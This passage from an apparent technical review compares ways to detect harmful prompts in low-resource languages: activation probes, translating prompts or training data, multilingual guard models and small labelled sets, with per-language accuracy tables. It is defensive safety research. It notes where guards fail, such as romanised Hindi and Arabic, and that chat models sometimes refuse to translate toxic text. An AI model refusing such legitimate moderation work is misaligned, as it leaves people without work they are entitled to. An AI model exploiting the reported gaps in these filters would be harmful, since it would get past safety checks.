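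That distance may have little to do with harm. The safe English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the safe Twi texts from a collection of translated sentences, and the safe texts in the other languages from sets of chatbot instructions. If the safe Twi texts are mostly statements, part of r will be the difference between statements and questions. The English difference also includes whatever distinguishes its two sources, and there is no reason to expect these source differences to point the same way.

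Localisation changed the results only a little, but the test was fairly weak. In one published Swahili example, the localised prompt only replaces *bandia* with *feki*, another word for "fake". The difference vectors for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, partly because both subtract the same average of safe prompts. Prompts built around local schemes, places or slang might change the vectors more.

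### Which results fit together

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank prompts well even when its retained share is small. Suppose harmful prompts score on average 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 1 point higher in Swahili, a retained share of 10%. If the Swahili scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, AUROC is 0.92. If the standard deviation is 2.5, AUROC is 0.61. The retained share doesn't measure this spread, so Twi's 8.6% in Qwen could come from either a useful probe or a nearly useless one.

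The small shares also fit the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found. In this example, an English threshold of 5 would miss nearly every harmful Swahili prompt in both cases. Resetting the threshold would help a lot in the first case but very little in the second.

Scale can't explain the negative shares, which make up half of the table. A negative share means that the average harmful prompt scores below the average safe one, so AUROC would normally be below 0.5. Yet Aziz and colleagues found good separation in Swahili and Amharic with the same Qwen and Llama models:

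| | Aziz and colleagues | Balani and Panda | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction learned from | Ten high-resource languages | English | English |
| Harmless test prompts | Translated Alpaca | Translated Alpaca or XSTest | A different source for each language or group of languages |
| Layer in Qwen | 15 | 13 (easy), 23 (hard) | 16 |
| Swahili in Qwen | AUROC far above 0.5 | AUROC 0.991 (easy), 0.786 (hard) | −1.1% retained |
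| Amharic in Qwen | AUROC far above 0.5 | AUROC 0.977 (easy), 0.561 (hard) | −1.2% retained |

The layers in Qwen are close together, apart from the one for the hard test. Learning from ten languages can't be the main explanation either, because Balani and Panda's English-only probe did just as well with easy negatives. The mismatched safe prompts are the most likely reason for the negative shares. Oppong and colleagues could check this by translating one set of safe prompts into all four languages. They could also report AUROC there, which would allow a direct comparison. Their probe results give only average probabilities of harm, which can be low because of either a shifted threshold or a missing signal.

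The disagreement between Aziz et al. and Balani and Panda is harder to resolve. Both found that probes transfer well with easy negatives, but only Balani and Panda tested hard negatives across languages. Balani and Panda's results are good evidence that testing with easy negatives makes a probe look better than it is in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. They are weaker evidence that the models represent harm poorly in those languages, because the harmful prompts and the layer also changed, and some of the harmless prompts may have changed meaning in translation. A fairer test would keep the model, the layer and the harmful prompts fixed, change only the harmless prompts, and have native speakers write both kinds of prompt.

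Nobody seems to have tested whether a few labelled examples can correct the threshold when the negatives are hard. They could hardly help in Amharic, because no threshold is useful at an AUROC of 0.561. Swahili's AUROC of 0.786 would also be too low for a filter. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 11% of harmful ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still catch only about 20%.

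## Translation, multilingual guard models and small labelled sets

A developer with no Swahili labels has alternatives to aligning embedding spaces. The developer can machine-translate each prompt into English for an English classifier, or machine-translate the English training data into Swahili once, before launch. A multilingual guard model may already handle Swahili, or native speakers can label a few hundred texts.

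| Method | What it needs | Work per prompt | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the prompt | A translation system, always running | Translation, then classification | The translation loses the harm |
| Translate the training data | A translation system, used once | One classifier | Training texts don't read like real prompts |
| Multilingual guard | A model that has seen the language | One model, usually of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters | Misses or false alarms in languages with little training data |
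| A few hundred labels | Native speakers and a pretrained model | One classifier | The labelled texts cover too few topics |
| Map | Word vectors from a lot of text, plus word pairs | Looking up and averaging vectors | The map misplaces harmful words |

### Translating each prompt

Errors compound when one system feeds another. If translation preserves the harm in 90% of harmful prompts and the English classifier catches 80% of those, recall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and a perfect classifier would raise it only to 90%.

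Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested the method on toxic posts and comments in 17 languages. They combined several translation systems, from Meta's dedicated NLLB model to GPT-4o, with ready-made toxicity classifiers. For each language, they compared the best combination with the best classifier that read the original text but had learned from a different kind of data. They also tested classifiers trained on matching data, where these existed. These are some of the AUROCs:

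| Language | Original text | Translated text | Original text, matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Translation scored higher in 13 of the 16 languages where the first comparison was possible. But in four of the 13 (Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada and Tamil), even translation scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Scores for Hindi and Hebrew were also below 0.5. Since each score is the best of many combinations, weak classifiers alone can hardly explain this. A fault in the data, such as reversed labels, seems more likely, especially as the five Indian languages share one dataset.

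Without those six languages, translation does better in nine out of ten, and the average AUROC rises from 0.750 to 0.855. This is good evidence for translation in languages with plenty of text. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because a developer without labels could not have known which combination to pick.

The evidence for low-resource languages is much thinner. Bell and colleagues report that translation helps more in languages with more web text. But leaving Amharic aside, the six languages with suspicious scores are also the six with the least text, so whatever went wrong with those datasets could have produced much of the trend. They found a similar trend with an automatic measure of translation quality, though the plot covers only seven languages, including Hindi. Amharic fits neither trend, as it has by far the least text of the 17 languages and the highest score. That result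 comes from 1,501 posts translated by a small general-purpose model, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Chat models also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often in Thai. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language and raised AUROC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. In some low-resource languages, it made detection worse.

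A translation system has one advantage over a word map, which is that it translates whole phrases. It can render *porca puttana* as "damn it", whereas a word map can only place *puttana* near "whore".

### Translating the training data

If a developer translates the labelled English texts instead, the translation system is not needed after training. Its mistakes also do less damage. An English classifier will miss a harmful prompt that loses its meaning in translation, but a training text that loses its meaning adds only one wrong label among thousands, and a classifier can usually tolerate some of those.

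Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian*, compared both uses of translation with two ways of collecting Ukrainian data. They translated 24,616 English comments, gathered 12,606 texts by searching for obscene words and adding harmless ones, and paid people to label 3,000 tweets. They then fine-tuned XLM-R on each set. They also tried adapters, small extra layers that let a multilingual model learn the task in English and then switch to Ukrainian. The columns show F1 on three kinds of test text:

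| Method | Translated comments | Texts sorted by keyword | Tweets labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each text into English | – | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Adapters, English labels only | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Train on translated comments | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Train on texts sorted by keyword | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Train on tweets labelled by people | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the last column, which is the closest to real use, translating the training data did about as well as translating every text, and it needs only one model at run time. Both beat the adapters, the only method in the table that used neither translated text nor Ukrainian labels.

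The classifier trained on three thousand human labels did far better still, though its score of 0.99 surely overstates how good it is. The training and test tweets came from the same collection, and Dementieva and colleagues counted texts as toxic only if they contained vulgar language, which is easier to spot than a politely worded request for a weapon. A convenient test set can also mislead. The classifier trained on keyword-sorted texts scored 0.99 on texts sorted by the same keywords but 0.48, no better than guessing, on tweets that people had judged.

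Some comments that were toxic in English were no longer toxic after translation into Ukrainian. This happened even though the researchers had chosen the open-source Opus system over NLLB because it preserved obscene words better, and native speakers had approved 90% of a sample of its translations.

### Thirteen languages for a hundred

Translating the training data into every language would be expensive, so Bansal and Mishra asked how few languages would do. They chose them for CREST in four steps:

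1. Translate a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, run them all through XLM-R and average the vectors for each language.
2. Sort the 100 averages into eight clusters.
3. Pick one or two languages with plenty of text from each cluster, 13 in all.
4. Translate 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 and fine-tune XLM-R on everything.

The larger version, with 560 million parameters, came close to its English score on machine-translated tests in low-resource languages outside the 13. For example, it averaged 83.9 in Hausa and 84.1 in Sinhala.

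These F1 averages have the same weakness as OmniGuard's accuracy figures, because three of the six test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts. One of the others, from JailbreakBench, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7. CREST scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, so in Thai it did barely better than flagging everything.

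The clusters may matter less than Bansal and Mishra suggest. On six languages from the Indian cluster, a model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 and one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model scored only 0.8 points higher than the Hindi-trained one. Training on both languages raised the average in both clusters but lowered the JailbreakBench score, as would happen if the model had started to flag more inputs.

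Training on data translated into the target language added almost nothing over training only on Hindi. For Assamese, the translated data gave 84.7, compared with 83.9 for the Hindi model. For Sindhi, the Hindi model was slightly ahead, at 86.1 against 85.6. If a multilingual model already handles a related language well, a developer can probably skip translating training data into the smaller one, though this evidence comes from machine-translated tests. Results on natively collected prompts were mixed. The larger CREST scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in Indian languages, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, where the smaller version scored 69.4.

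### The guard models of 2026

Newer guards use more languages and more data, but most are still trained on translated English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two guards, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages, including Swahili, isiZulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. For each harmful prompt, its developers wrote a harmless one with similar words and translated both. For an early version, they had translated only the harmful prompts. That version learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it confidently flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today".

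That problem persists. The smaller guard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 22.1% in English. The larger one still flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. These figures match the overall averages only if the Indic group is Hindi alone and the Southeast Asian group is Thai alone, as in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark made largely of human-checked machine translations. So the high rates occur in two languages with a great deal of text. The breakdown by language group omits the seven African languages.

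Their translations were the hardest to produce. One provider's Yoruba output often collapsed into repeated words. A model that checked whether translations kept the harmful intent of the originals rejected 29 of 30 in Amharic, although they passed the developers' other accuracy checks. The developers therefore switched off the intent check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Azime and colleagues came closer to native text. They had a language model write scenarios set in particular African countries, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each, and people from those countries reviewed the scenarios and labelled the prompts. Software then translated the prompts and native speakers corrected them. This produced 9,607 training prompts in ten languages, as well as a test set. Training on about a thousand prompts per language made small guards competitive with models up to 30 times their size, although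 the test was easier than real traffic because its prompts came from the same process as the training prompts.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) had people judge AI answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. A Qwen guard agreed with them on all 50 in Korean, 43 in Bengali and 35 in Swahili. With so few answers, the true agreement rate for Swahili could be from about 56% to 81%. The annotators also read Korean translations of the answers, so this was not a fully native test.

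*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* used short texts that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. The guards had to rank hateful statements without slurs above harmless texts that look hateful, such as replies to abuse:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Individual native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
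| Polish | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The guards' figures are AUROCs, and the figures for people are the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones. Both guards scored close to chance in the last two rows, although PolyGuard's training covered Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard and Qwen's guard were designed to judge requests to an AI system, so hate speech is a slightly unfair test. But the test was equally unfair in English, and the guards did much better there.

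Informal spelling is a gap in the training data too. *HaloGuard 1.0* instructed its translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, and *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that neither PolyGuard nor CultureGuard directly studied Bangla in Latin letters or mixed with English. *IndicGuard* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter guard on ten Indian languages and English, and tests it on six smaller languages left out of its training, including Dogri and Konkani.

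### What a few hundred labels buy

The most careful study of small labelled sets is still *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, from 2022. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10 to 2,000 labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian, and repeated each test with ten random samples. Some of the multilingual models had first learned from 20,000 English posts. The table averages macro-F1 over the five languages:

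| Model | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 44 | 65 | 72 |
| Multilingual, English posts first | 59 | 68 | 72 |
| Trained on one language | 46 | 67 | 74 |

English labels help a lot at 20 target-language labels and hardly at all at 2,000. The researchers fitted a curve, F = a + b ln N, to the scores for N labels. Averaging their results for the multilingual model that learned from English first gives

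F ≈ 52.1 + 2.8 ln N

Each doubling of N adds about 1.9 points, whether from 20 to 40 labels or from 1,000 to 2,000. Since ln N is zero when N is 1, a is the estimated score with a single label, although the study treats it as the score with no labels. At 300 labels, the formula gives 68, 16 points more than with one label.

Two of the five languages, Spanish and Italian, also appear in the tests of aligned word vectors. English classifiers transferred using the best of those vectors, which were hate-specific, scored 57.5 in Spanish and 60.3 in Italian. With 200 labels, the multilingual model scored 75 in Spanish and 73 in Italian. The gap of 13 to 18 points is only a rough guide because the test posts and classifiers differ. Part of the gap also comes from the better model. But the vectors needed ten million tweets in each language and a dictionary of more than ten thousand word pairs.

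Labelling may even take less work than writing seed pairs. At 30 seconds per text, three people could each label 300 texts in two and a half hours, or seven and a half hours in total. A bilingual speaker would need a day or two to write 500 seed pairs. The full labelling effort would be larger, since the 2022 study also used 300 to 500 labelled posts per language as a development set. Its datasets were 12% to 42% hateful, and finding that many harmful texts in ordinary traffic takes extra work.

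Training on more examples from a narrow sample can make a classifier worse on other text. The same models were also tested on Multilingual HateCheck, the collection of natively written or checked cases on which the guard models later did badly in Arabic. The model trained first on English scored 60 in Arabic after 20 labelled tweets, 50 after 200 and 31 after 2,000, while its score on tweets from the same source as the training data rose from 52 to 70. Those tweets came from a search for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects, and as the model trained on more of them, it increasingly classified everything else as harmless. In Spanish, the HateCheck score fell only from 83 to 80. The study therefore recommends labelling a small batch first and drawing texts from several sources.

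Labels are also the only way to find out whether a filter works. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* estimates that, if the normal error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is ten points higher, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference. Missed harm and false alarms need separate sets of cases. A developer who uses a map still needs these test cases, so the map saves only the training labels, and a couple of hundred of those already bring most of the benefit.

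### Where a map might still be preferred

Few languages have enough text for embedding alignment but no usable translation system. Mapping one embedding space to another takes only a few hundred word pairs, far fewer than the sentence pairs needed to train a translation system, but it also requires good word vectors, which take at least a million sentences of ordinary text. NLLB covers about 200 languages, while the Goldfish developers found the equivalent of 1000 MB of English text for only 83.

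For very small hardware, a developer can compute each word's harm score once and discard the vectors, because the scores are fixed when the classifier averages word vectors. A list of 200,000 scores takes up 0.8 MB, plus a few megabytes for the words themselves, and would work on almost any phone. The smaller CREST has 279 million parameters and takes over 500 MB at two bytes per parameter. But a developer can also build the word list without a map, by translating the English training data or having a large multilingual guard label ordinary Swahili text, then fitting the word scores directly to the result, so the map is useful here only if translation and guard models both fail.

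XLM-R's hundred languages do not include Yoruba, Igbo or isiZulu, so CREST does not cover them. The Yoruba Wikipedia has only about 50,000 sentences, far too few to align a Yoruba embedding space reliably with an English one. Google Translate handles Yoruba, and Azime and colleagues used it for their first drafts. If a developer could collect millions of Yoruba sentences, it would probably be better to train a multilingual model further on them than to use them for alignment, because the model would take word order into account.

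Hindi and Bangla written in Latin letters may be the most promising candidates for alignment. Both guards in the table scored close to chance on romanised Hindi, people write a great deal of it online, and the English words mixed into it would supply ready-made seed pairs. However, its spelling is inconsistent, and maps trained on Twitter text have performed poorly. The obvious alternative to compare is converting the text back to its usual script and running an ordinary guard. A few hundred labelled messages would be enough for a first test of both approaches.
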